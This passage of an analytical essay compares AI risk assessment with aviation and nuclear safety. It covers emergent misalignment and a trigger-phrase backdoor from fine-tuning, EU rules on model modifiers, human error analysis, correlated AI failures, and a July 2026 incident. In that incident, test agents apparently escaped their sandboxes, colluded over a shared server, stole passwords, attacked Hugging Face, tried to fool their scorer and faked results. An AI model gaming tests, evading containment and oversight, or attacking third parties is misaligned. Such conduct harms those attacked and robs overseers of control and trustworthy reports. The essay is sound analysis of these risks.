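| Correct code | Almost none |
| The same flawed code, when the user had asked for it for a security class | Almost none |
| Mostly harmless requests, plus some harmful ones that the assistant obeyed | Very few |

The class comparison is the most informative because it used the same flawed programs. The model did not become misaligned, so the flaws alone were not enough to cause misalignment. The difference was whether the assistant appeared to be deceiving the user. One plausible explanation is that training on deceptive answers made the model more like a malicious character in general, not only when writing code.

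In a further experiment, the flawed code appeared only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model often gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present, but did so in fewer than one case in a thousand when it was absent. By the rule of three, an assessor who did not know the phrase would have needed to ask at least 3,000 questions to be fairly sure of seeing one misaligned answer.

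Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans. Evans described the survey only briefly, and rating a result as surprising is not the same as forecasting it, but the survey avoids the problem of hindsight.

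Later work suggests that the effect extends beyond one model and beyond training on code. In 2025, other researchers produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice on extreme sports. *Nature* published a longer version of the original study in January 2026, with rates of misalignment as high as 50 per cent. OpenAI researchers also found a pattern in GPT-4o's computations that grew stronger with misalignment, and reported that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the effect. It may therefore be fairly easy to detect and repair once someone thinks to look for it.

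### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as writing technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce those risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too.

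The underlying test resembles the one for substantial modification. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the modifier may become a provider if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training computation should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

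According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, modifiers who cross the threshold usually have duties only for their own changes. If the model has systemic risk, however, they must take on all the systemic-risk duties. The threshold does not apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the developer's later training counts as part of the same model's life, however much computation it uses, so the developer remains responsible throughout.

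To see how high the threshold is, suppose that each of the 6,000 examples of flawed code was 300 tokens long, or 1.8 million tokens in all. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, in which the effect was weaker but still present. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the fine-tuning needed about

6 × 32 billion × 1.8 million ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

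A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², nearly 100,000 times as much. The gap is even wider relative to the model's actual training. Alibaba trained models in this family on as many as 18 trillion tokens, and a third of that is over three million times the 1.8 million tokens of flawed code. O'Brien's 300 million tokens of text on biological threats would also fall far short of a third of the roughly 550 billion tokens his team had used to train its model.

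The threshold is meant to be high. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will not make anyone a provider, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach it. One advantage is that a hospital that trains a model on its discharge letters does not need a lawyer. A company can also work out before it starts whether the rule applies. Computation is a reasonable guide to some dangers, since teaching a model a new science usually takes a lot of it.

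The amount of computation used to modify a model is a poor guide to how the change affects the hazard. Removing refusals takes very little computation, and so did making a model broadly malicious. Abilities can sometimes improve with little computation too. In early 2025, a team led by Niklas Muennighoff fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked problems, which took under half an hour on 16 chips. Its score on a 30-question mathematics exam rose from 8 to 17, partly because the team also made it think for longer.

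The threshold can also cover changes that add no danger. A company that used 40 per cent of the original computation to teach a model Finnish and Estonian would presumably become a provider, though the model might be no more dangerous than before. Tonnage has the same weakness under REACH.

The Commission could correct some of this without new legislation, because the threshold is only indicative and the underlying test concerns a change's effects. For example, it could say that any change that disables a model's safeguards is significant. That rule would cover a company that openly sells uncensored models, but it would do little about someone who posts one anonymously, because regulators can't enforce a duty to file documents against people they can't find.

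### Comparing aircraft with models

| | Aircraft | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a small change | Engineering, certification and time on the ground | Often tens of dollars | Often tens of dollars |
| Who can make it | A company with an approval, and licensed mechanics | Customers whom the developer accepts | Anyone with the file and a rented computer |
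| Records | Papers for each aircraft | Training data and results on the developer's servers | Whatever the modifier chooses to publish |
| Withdrawal | The regulator can ground the aircraft | The developer can delete the altered model | A website can remove its copy, but not the others |

OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens to fine-tune GPT-4o, so the 1.8 million tokens in the example would cost $45. There are also far more modified models than modified MD-11s. McDonnell Douglas built only 200 of the aircraft, whereas Alibaba said in 2025 that developers had made over 100,000 models from its Qwen family. Most of these models are probably harmless, and many differ only slightly from each other, but no regulator could spend even a day reviewing each one.

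The difference in numbers matters more because modified models are harder to trace than modified aircraft. After the Swissair crash, investigators could quickly establish who else had the entertainment system. FlightGlobal reported that Swissair was believed to be the only airline using it, and that Alitalia had fitted it to five MD-11s but not put it into operation. Nobody can make such a list for an open-weight model, because although many modifiers name the original model on the download page, anyone who wants to conceal it can leave it out. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues make tools for tracing harmful models to their origin a research priority, which suggests that reliable tracing is still far off.

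Aircraft engineers can't count on the effects of a small change staying local. The entertainment system was a small addition to the cabin, and it undermined a procedure in the cockpit. But an engineer with the wiring diagram and the smoke checklist could have traced that effect and found in an afternoon that the switch left the system on. Betley and colleagues had no such diagram connecting fine-tuning on flawed code to opinions about enslaving humans, and researchers who knew the field well did not expect a connection. The warmth training described in the first section also had effects well beyond the trait its trainers were changing.

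Anyone who modifies a model can partly make up for the missing diagram by repeating all the original tests after any change, not just those that seem relevant. A company that trained a model on its own code would normally test only the model's programming. Eight questions about other subjects could have revealed the problem in Betley's main experiment, and asking them takes little time. These tests would not catch the version with a hidden trigger, though a company is unlikely to create such a trigger by accident.

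The fourth condition therefore still holds, at some expense, for a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer knows when the model has changed, can test it again and can switch it off. This differs from the aircraft case only in degree, and the developer may be better placed than the FAA was because it can inspect the customer's training data directly.

For an open-weight model, testing the published file more thoroughly gives no assurance about the versions other people will make from it. That is a difference in kind, as long as the assessment covers only that file. Developers can do better by assessing the most dangerous version they can produce themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If that version is not dangerous, they need not know who will modify the model or how. This method gives a rough upper limit on the dangers the developer has thought of, and the limit is only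 as reliable as the developer's effort to produce a dangerous version. The limit also has to hold for years, because someone may later find a better way to fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot recall it.

Ordinary products have always been open to tampering, so the possibility of alteration does not by itself set general-purpose models apart. But removing the guard from a circular saw affects only that saw, while a person who removes a model's safeguards can give the result to thousands of strangers in a day. Open-source software is a closer comparison, since programmers can also copy and share a modified program. However, they usually write a program for a particular purpose, and deleting a few lines from a text editor does not turn it into a hacking tool. A general-purpose model may already have the dangerous ability, with only its safeguards preventing its use. Developers lose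 all control over such a model once they publish it.

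## Human operators: estimating people's errors and guarding against deliberate acts

Engineers have a detailed design for an aircraft but not for its pilot, who can press any switch in the cockpit, in any order and for any reason. People who think general-purpose AI is nothing new can therefore argue that engineered systems have long included an open-ended agent, the human operator.

Operators do things that no designer would have listed. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and disabled much of the emergency cooling for one reactor.

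Power companies and airlines estimate how often human operators make mistakes, and they arrange the work so that one person can do only limited harm, whether by mistake or on purpose. Comparing AI to human operators is reassuring only if these methods also work for AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision.

### Putting a number on human error

To estimate the risk of a nuclear accident, engineers need to know how often people fail as well as how often pumps do. They estimate human error rates through human reliability analysis. One widely used method is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). SPAR-H uses a base error rate of 1 in 100 for diagnosis, which means judging what is happening and what to do about it, and 1 in 1,000 for actions such as closing a valve.

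The analyst then adjusts the rate for eight conditions: time, stress, complexity, training, procedures, instruments, fitness for duty and how the team works. High stress or moderate complexity doubles the rate. Poor instruments multiply it by 10 and misleading ones by 50. Good conditions lower it. For example, extra time to make a diagnosis cuts it to a tenth.

Suppose a tube breaks in a steam generator, the part of a nuclear plant where hot radioactive water inside thin tubes boils clean water outside them. Radioactive water leaks into the steam, and the operators have to work out which of the plant's three generators is leaking and close it off. If they are under high stress, the problem is moderately complex and the instruments are poor, the multipliers come to 2 × 2 × 10 = 40, and the chance of a wrong diagnosis seems to be 0.01 × 40 = 40 per cent. But if the analyst rates the instruments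 as misleading, the multipliers come to 200 and the chance of a wrong diagnosis to 200 per cent, which is impossible.

When three or more conditions are adverse, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction. If B is the base rate and M is the product of the multipliers, the chance of failure is

P = (B × M) ÷ (B × (M − 1) + 1).

With poor instruments, this gives 0.4 ÷ 1.39, or 29 per cent. With misleading ones, it gives 2 ÷ 2.99, or 67 per cent. The formula multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability, so the result never reaches 100 per cent, however bad the conditions. For poor instruments, a base rate of 1 per cent means odds of 1 to 99, and multiplying by 40 makes them 40 to 99, which is 40 chances in 139.

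The crew must also close the right valves. High stress doubles the base error rate for this step from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The analyst adds this to the 29 per cent for the diagnosis, so nearly all the risk comes from the diagnosis.

SPAR-H looks more exact than it is, since one judgement about the instruments moved the estimate from 29 to 67 per cent. It also can't be applied until someone has identified the possible error. An analyst could have used it to estimate how often workers at Browns Ferry would misread a gauge, but it would not have led anyone to consider that a worker might start a fire with a candle.

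### The test at Halden

Organisations from ten countries tested this kind of analysis at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, and the NRC published the overall results in *The International HRA Empirical Study*. Fourteen crews of operators from the same power station each faced an easy and a hard version of two simulated emergencies. One was a broken steam generator tube, and the other was a loss of feedwater, in which the steam generators stop receiving the water that carries off the reactor's heat.

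Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods, including SPAR-H, to predict how likely the crews were to fail at 15 tasks. The crews did not know which emergencies to expect, the analysts did not know how the crews had done, and the staff who assessed the crews did not know the predictions.

In the hard version of the broken tube, the radiation instruments that should have identified the leaking generator failed, and 7 of the 14 crews did not identify it and close it off. That 50 per cent lies between the two SPAR-H estimates in the example above. In the hard version of the feedwater emergency, two of the three gauges for the water level in the steam generators were wrong. The crews had to let hot water out of the reactor and pump cold water in before the generators boiled dry. Seven of ten crews started too late (simulator problems spoiled the other four runs), but all ten started in time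 in the easy version. Another display showed the levels correctly, but the crews were too absorbed in following the procedure for restoring the feedwater to consider it.

Taken together, the analysts predicted fairly well which tasks would be hardest. They were much worse at predicting how often crews would fail, and many underestimated the failures on the hardest tasks. Analysts also disagreed widely about the same task. Even without the highest and lowest prediction for each task, the rest typically differed by a factor of about 10 for the feedwater tasks and about 100 for the broken tube tasks, where one team might expect a failure once in 1,000 attempts and another once in 10. No method consistently overestimated failure rates, so regulators can't treat any one method's answers as a safe upper limit.

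The analysts also tended to assume that a crew that had failed once would probably fail again. One common rule for strongly linked tasks averages the second task's failure rate with 100 per cent, so a 2 per cent chance of failure becomes 51 per cent. At that rate, seven crews would all succeed at the second task less than 1 per cent of the time. But all seven crews that started cooling too late in the hard feedwater emergency still started it before the reactor core was damaged. The NRC thinks analysts should pay more attention to the new information a crew receives as an emergency develops.

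Fourteen crews are too few to check predictions for easy tasks. If none of them failed, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 13 per cent, by the study's calculation, so nearly any prediction would have fitted the result. The study also couldn't fully separate the effect of a method from the skill of the people using it. A smaller American follow-up addressed this by comparing analysts who used the same method, and Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014) discuss its results in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*. NRC staff have since developed another method, which Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) describe in detail in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*.

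The second condition, that behaviour on tested inputs predicts behaviour on untested ones, therefore holds only roughly for people. Nuclear plants can tolerate this because they don't rely on an exact estimate of human error. Reactors shut themselves down automatically, and important pumps have backups. In the feedwater emergency, the crews also had time to recover from their first failure.

### Errors of commission

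Engineers distinguish errors of omission, in which a person leaves out a necessary step, from errors of commission, in which a person does something harmful. Omissions are fairly easy to list, because a procedure with 30 steps has 30 possible omissions. Errors of commission are much harder to list. A control room with 1,000 switches offers up to 1,000 wrong moves at any moment, and about a million ways to make two in a row. Many would be harmless, but which ones depends on the state of the plant.

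Some wrong acts are slips, as when an operator presses the switch next to the one he meant to press. Designers can make slips less common by spacing the switches out. Other wrong acts are what *Human centered modeling in human reliability analysis* calls errors of intention, in which the operator does what he means to do but has misunderstood the situation.

The best-known example is the accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting water escape from the reactor. The emergency pumps came on automatically, but the gauge the operators relied on read high, so they thought the system had too much water and cut the flow back. About half the core melted. The operators were trying to protect the plant, and they had been trained to worry about overfilling it.

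For this reason, the NRC (2000) published ATHEANA, a method that includes a structured search for errors of commission. The analyst starts from something the plant can't do without, such as emergency cooling, and asks what an operator could do to stop it. The analyst then looks for a situation in which a competent person would think this was the right thing to do, such as when a gauge reads too high. Starting from vital functions gives a much shorter list than going through the switches one by one, because a plant has far fewer vital functions than switches.

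At Halden, ATHEANA and similar methods produced richer descriptions of how crews might go wrong, and the crews often did behave in those ways. But the probabilities were not necessarily more accurate, because analysts still had to use their judgement to convert each description into a number. The methods also apply only to people who are trying to do their job.

### Germanwings Flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf. When it reached its cruising height of 38,000 feet, the captain left the cockpit, and the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain buzzed to come back in and then banged on the door, but the co-pilot did not open it. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft flew into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

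France's air accident investigators concluded that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately. He had rehearsed on the flight to Barcelona that morning, briefly selecting an altitude of 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. Nobody noticed because air traffic control had already told the aircraft to descend.

SPAR-H does have a condition for fitness for duty, and an analyst who knew that the co-pilot was ill could have multiplied his error rate by five. But the result would have been the chance that he set the wrong altitude by mistake, and he set it deliberately. Nuclear regulators deal with sabotage in their security rules instead, which call for background checks and for staff to watch for odd behaviour in colleagues.

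The cockpit door made things worse. Airlines had fitted reinforced doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out. Crew members outside could enter an emergency code in case both pilots had passed out, but a person inside could block it in case a hijacker had forced someone to reveal the code. The designers considered an unconscious pilot and a threatening passenger, but their solution gave complete control to a pilot who locked out his colleague. This had already happened in November 2013, when the captain of a LAM Mozambique Airlines flight locked out his co-pilot and crashed the plane in Namibia, killing 33 people.

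Medical checks didn't stop the co-pilot either. He had severe depression during his training, and the authorities knew about it. He passed his last medical examination in July 2014, and his symptoms returned that December. Over the next few months he saw several doctors, one of whom advised treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Some of them wrote notes saying he was unfit for work, but he did not give the later ones to the airline, and the doctors did not report him. The investigators thought he was afraid of losing his right to fly. The fourth condition failed because his health had changed since the examiner approved him, and the fifth failed because he hid the change from the people who would have reassessed him.

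Within three days, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended that at least two crew members stay in the cockpit at all times. If one pilot went to the toilet, a cabin attendant would come in, as US airlines already required. The attendant could let the pilot back in, and it is harder to crash an aircraft in front of someone.

The agency relaxed its advice in 2016 and let airlines decide after assessing the risks. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, dropped the rule in 2017, as did other German airlines. They argued that the rule made the cockpit door open more often and stay open longer, which gave a hijacker a better chance. Deliberate crashes by pilots and hijackings are both so rare that accident statistics can hardly show which danger matters more.

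European rules that took effect in 2021 require airlines to assess pilots' mental health before the pilots start flying for them, and to offer a support programme in which pilots can talk to other pilots. Such programmes give sick pilots a way to ask for help without ending their careers. Stricter screening would not identify many murderers, because few pilots with suicidal thoughts deliberately crash a plane. In an anonymous survey that Alexander Wu, Joseph Allen and colleagues at Harvard published in 2016, 75 of 1,848 airline pilots, about 4 per cent, reported suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. If there are 300,000 airline pilots in the world and the sample is typical, about 12,000 would report such thoughts, whereas deliberate airline crashes happen less than once a year.

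### Do the same protections work for AI agents?

An airline can employ thousands of pilots without listing everything they might do, partly because people are biologically similar. Tiredness and stress affect nearly everybody in similar ways, so simulator tests in Norway can provide evidence about a crew in Ohio. Pilots' wish to stay alive also usually protects their passengers.

AI agents do not get tired, and analysts have no equivalent set of multipliers for them. An agent's reliability can depend on things that would hardly matter to a person, such as whether a request is in the past tense. But AI agents are much easier to test than people. The Halden researchers had 14 crews, while a developer can put an agent through the same simulated emergency 10,000 times. If it never fails, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.03 per cent, as long as the tests are realistic and the agent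 does not recognise them as tests.

Engineers have also had a long time to study people. A pilot born in 1995 makes much the same kinds of mistakes as one born in 1945, so lessons from old accidents remain useful. By contrast, OpenAI's leading model changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in 13 months. Some lessons about one model probably apply to its successor, but someone has to check which ones.

Training makes people more predictable as well as more skilled, and instructors watch trainee pilots for years. Developers train AI agents too, but they are less certain about the side effects. After training on flawed code, GPT-4o sometimes said that machines should enslave people. An electrician who learns a careless way to wire a plug may wire other plugs badly, but the lesson wouldn't lead him to a view like that.

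#### Speed and law

The speed at which a person works limits the damage they can do in an hour. If a clerk wrongly approves one payment a minute and a manager discovers the problem after an hour, there are 60 payments to reverse. If 1,000 copies of an AI agent made the same error at the same pace, there would be 60,000.

Ordinary software has had this problem for a long time. In August 2012, a faulty program at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and lost the firm more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. The remedy is a limit that works whatever the cause, such as a cap on the value of trades per minute. AI agents differ from ordinary software in degree here, and such limits work for them too, though they remove some of the speed that companies want from the agents.

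Fear of prison or of losing their job deters many people from causing harm. It did not deter the Germanwings co-pilot, who intended to die, and his fear of losing his licence gave him a reason to hide his illness. A court can't imprison an AI agent, and nobody knows whether the threat of a penalty would reliably influence one. But the law can hold the companies that build and use agents liable, just as it can make an employer pay for an accident caused by a careless driver. This will work best when investigators can establish whose agent caused the harm.

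#### Separate individuals

The most important difference is that pilots are separate people. When the Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his aircraft, that was almost no evidence that other pilots flying that morning would do the same. A second person in the cockpit offers protection because two people are very unlikely to both want to crash the plane. Banks require two employees to approve a large transfer for the same reason.

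People's errors are not completely independent, as the seven crews misled by the same faulty gauges showed. Machine failures aren't either, and nuclear engineers have had a method of accounting for this since the 1970s. Suppose each of two identical pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in a million attempts. But if 5 per cent of each pump's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a bad batch of grease, both will fail about once in 20,000 attempts (0.05 × 0.001). Engineers call the share of failures with a common cause the beta factor, and they reduce it by using different kinds of pump.

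For copies of one AI model, the beta factor could be close to 100 per cent on some tasks. Copies have the same parameters, so a request that misleads one will often mislead the others. Copies can still act differently because developers usually build some randomness into a model's choices. At the 29 per cent rate in the British government's trials of GPT-6 Astra, a company that gave 100 copies the same job under the same conditions could expect about 29 to carry out an unrequested attack. According to METR, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, though they were exchanging messages and may have influenced each other.

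Using models from several companies helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Chance alone would produce about 33 per cent on questions with four options. People would probably also agree more often than chance, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

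Models seem to resemble each other in open-ended writing too. Also in 2025, Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver." Such similarity is harmless in a poem, but in computer code it could leave thousands of programs with the same flaw.

These similarities weaken the plan of having one AI check another. Suppose that an agent makes a dangerous change to a company's software once in every 1,000 tasks. A human reviewer who misses one such change in ten would let one through in every 10,000 tasks. A reviewer that is a copy of the agent and misses nine in ten would let one through in about every 1,100 tasks, which is hardly better than no review. In 2025, Shashwat Goel, Jonas Geiping and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to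 models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

One advantage of the similarity between copies of a model is that testers who find a fault in one copy have found it in all of them, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can correct every copy at once. Airlines could not correct 300,000 pilots at once after the Germanwings crash, so they had to change the rules and wait for people to learn them.

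The second condition is in some ways easier to meet for honest mistakes by AI agents than for those by people, because developers can test agents so much more. Aviation never fully met the fifth condition, on deliberate acts, since any pilot can hide an illness or an intention from an examiner. Airlines could tolerate this because few pilots want to crash, and those few are scattered among thousands who do not. If an AI model concealed a dangerous tendency from its testers, every copy would have it, so using more copies as supervisors would not help. An independent check would help, such as a person who must approve each payment or a program that enforces a fixed limit. AI agents differ from human operators in degree as long as such a check can keep up with the agent and understand what it is doing, but they differ in kind if only another copy of the agent can check its work.

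## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: AI agents that broke out of a test

A spending limit or a second pilot restrains an operator only if the operator can't get around it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. Hundreds of them got around the barriers meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. The case is mainly relevant to the fifth condition, that the thing being assessed does not act on knowing that it is being assessed.

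Most of the facts come from reports published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI released a long technical report and a plainer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

### The test

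The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain a string of characters called a flag, which proves that it broke in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop customers from using its models for hacking, because it wanted to measure the most they could do.

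Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. But the sandboxes shared an internal server from which agents could install software. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

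Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also let some agents work for much longer than its customers can, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join in.

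### The attack

On 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that it could leave short messages on the shared server, and it used one to ask other agents for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the server as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. OpenAI had started at least tens of thousands of agents, so perhaps 6 per cent or fewer used the board.

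The agents divided up the work, and one of them sent out hundreds of assignments. Some recruited agents that were nearly out of working time and had them run experiments that would probably make those agents fail their own tasks. The agents were not always well organised, and some complained that others had ignored their requests to pause.

On 10 July, an agent found passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents used the passwords and some previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 servers, copied four private collections of code and obtained some private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. By then, many of the agents had stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

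### The motive

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how the test generated its flags within hours of setting up the message board, so they already had the answers when they attacked. In July, Fortune (2026) described the attack as a theft of the answers.

The agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether an agent got the flag in the intended way. They concluded that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that other people's ExploitGym results on Hugging Face would show how it worked. But OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first evening and passed.

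When this section says that an agent "concluded" or "hoped" something, it means that the agent wrote this in its chain of thought, the notes a model produces before it acts. Many agents recognised in these notes that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on as if someone in charge had approved. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

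At least a fifth of the agents studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own work. The investigators found faked results in 96 of about 1,300 records, all of them small trials that were easy to spot. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a misleading description.

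The report describes the investigation's limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential details from the report. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models. The records were too long to read in full, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. They also noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Their conclusion about the motive also relies on messages quoted in the report, in which the agents openly discussed the scorer.

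### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the shared server asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. Around then, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet use. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the alarm to agents taking ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

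On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The people leading the response had not understood that agents were using the server to communicate, and the next day the agents found another way to do it.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI's staff to look into the agents. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and realised that the two companies might be investigating the same attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face and made its involvement public on 21 July.

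OpenAI stopped the test and, on 25 July, stopped all use of the research model. It now requires automatic monitoring of the chain of thought whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. For the most serious alarms, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### What earlier work had foreseen

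OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' conduct to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Other people had already described most of the contributing factors, some of them long before.

Reward hacking, in which an AI games its scoring rule, is one of the oldest known problems in AI. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by circling to hit the same targets, without finishing the race. In September 2024, OpenAI reported a case much closer to the July attack. A fault had made one task in a hacking test impossible for its o1-preview model, so the model got into the system running the test and obtained the flag from there. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, stuck on hard research questions, had twice worked out which test it was taking, then found and decoded the answers.

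The message board had a precedent in computer security. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson showed that a program with no permission to send messages could still signal another, for example by locking and unlocking a file they both used. In 2025, Lewis Hammond and colleagues listed collusion between AI agents among the main risks of using many of them together.

Safety specialists had also started to apply formal methods. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses STPA, a method that looks for unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. Unsafe control actions include failing to act when action is needed, which describes the decision on 27 June not to stop the test. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published in February 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, lists warning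 signs that include pursuing unintended goals and changing behaviour to evade evaluation.

By late July, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks could not be solved in the intended way.

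The combination seems to have been new. None of these sources described hundreds of agents in supposedly separate tests forming a group, taking orders from one another and attacking an unrelated company because they misunderstood how they would be marked. The institute's scale of warning levels illustrates what people had assumed. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems people are using. The July attack began in a test and did its damage in a company's working systems, so it doesn't quite fit either.

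From late May, OpenAI's staff had evidence that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should have been able to do neither. A rule to stop any test when an agent gets out of its sandbox would have prevented the attack, even though OpenAI could not have predicted it in detail.

### A security lapse

Computer security specialists have mostly treated the attack as negligence, and the evidence for this is strong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI already monitored the chain of thought in much of its other work, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than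 a hundredfold when it ran the test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

Poor security explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a July report from the UK's AI Security Institute about a similar attempt, in which a model tried to break into the institute's own test system to find answers to an impossible task.

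Porcaro thinks American courts should treat advanced AI the way they treat blasting with dynamite. Courts normally make a company pay for an accident only if it was negligent. But some activities, such as blasting, remain dangerous no matter how careful people are, and a company that does them generally has to pay for the harm even if it wasn't negligent. If the July attack was purely a security lapse, the ordinary rule would be enough, because reasonable care would have prevented it. Porcaro's rule makes more sense if some agents will escape even a well-run test.

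### Aims that nobody assigned

The attack could also be a sign that AI systems pursue aims nobody gave them. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Others took part in experiments that risked their own scores, which an agent concerned only with its own score would have no reason to do. However, the recruiters often approached agents that were nearly out of time or expected the scorer to fail them anyway, so many had little to lose.

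OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that, during one of the runs, agents increasingly probed parts of the system they had no reason to touch and more often shared data with one another without permission. In some cases, such behaviour had earned a reward, so the training had reinforced it.

The simpler explanation is that everything the agents did was meant to help them pass the test. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot. A reader replied that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for that. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

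Both explanations are partly right. The agents' ultimate aim, a passing score, came from the test. Nobody had told them to pursue the intermediate aims that led to the damage, such as getting passwords and building up a group. Nothing in the reports suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face or to escape from OpenAI permanently. But OpenAI had not asked the investigators to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

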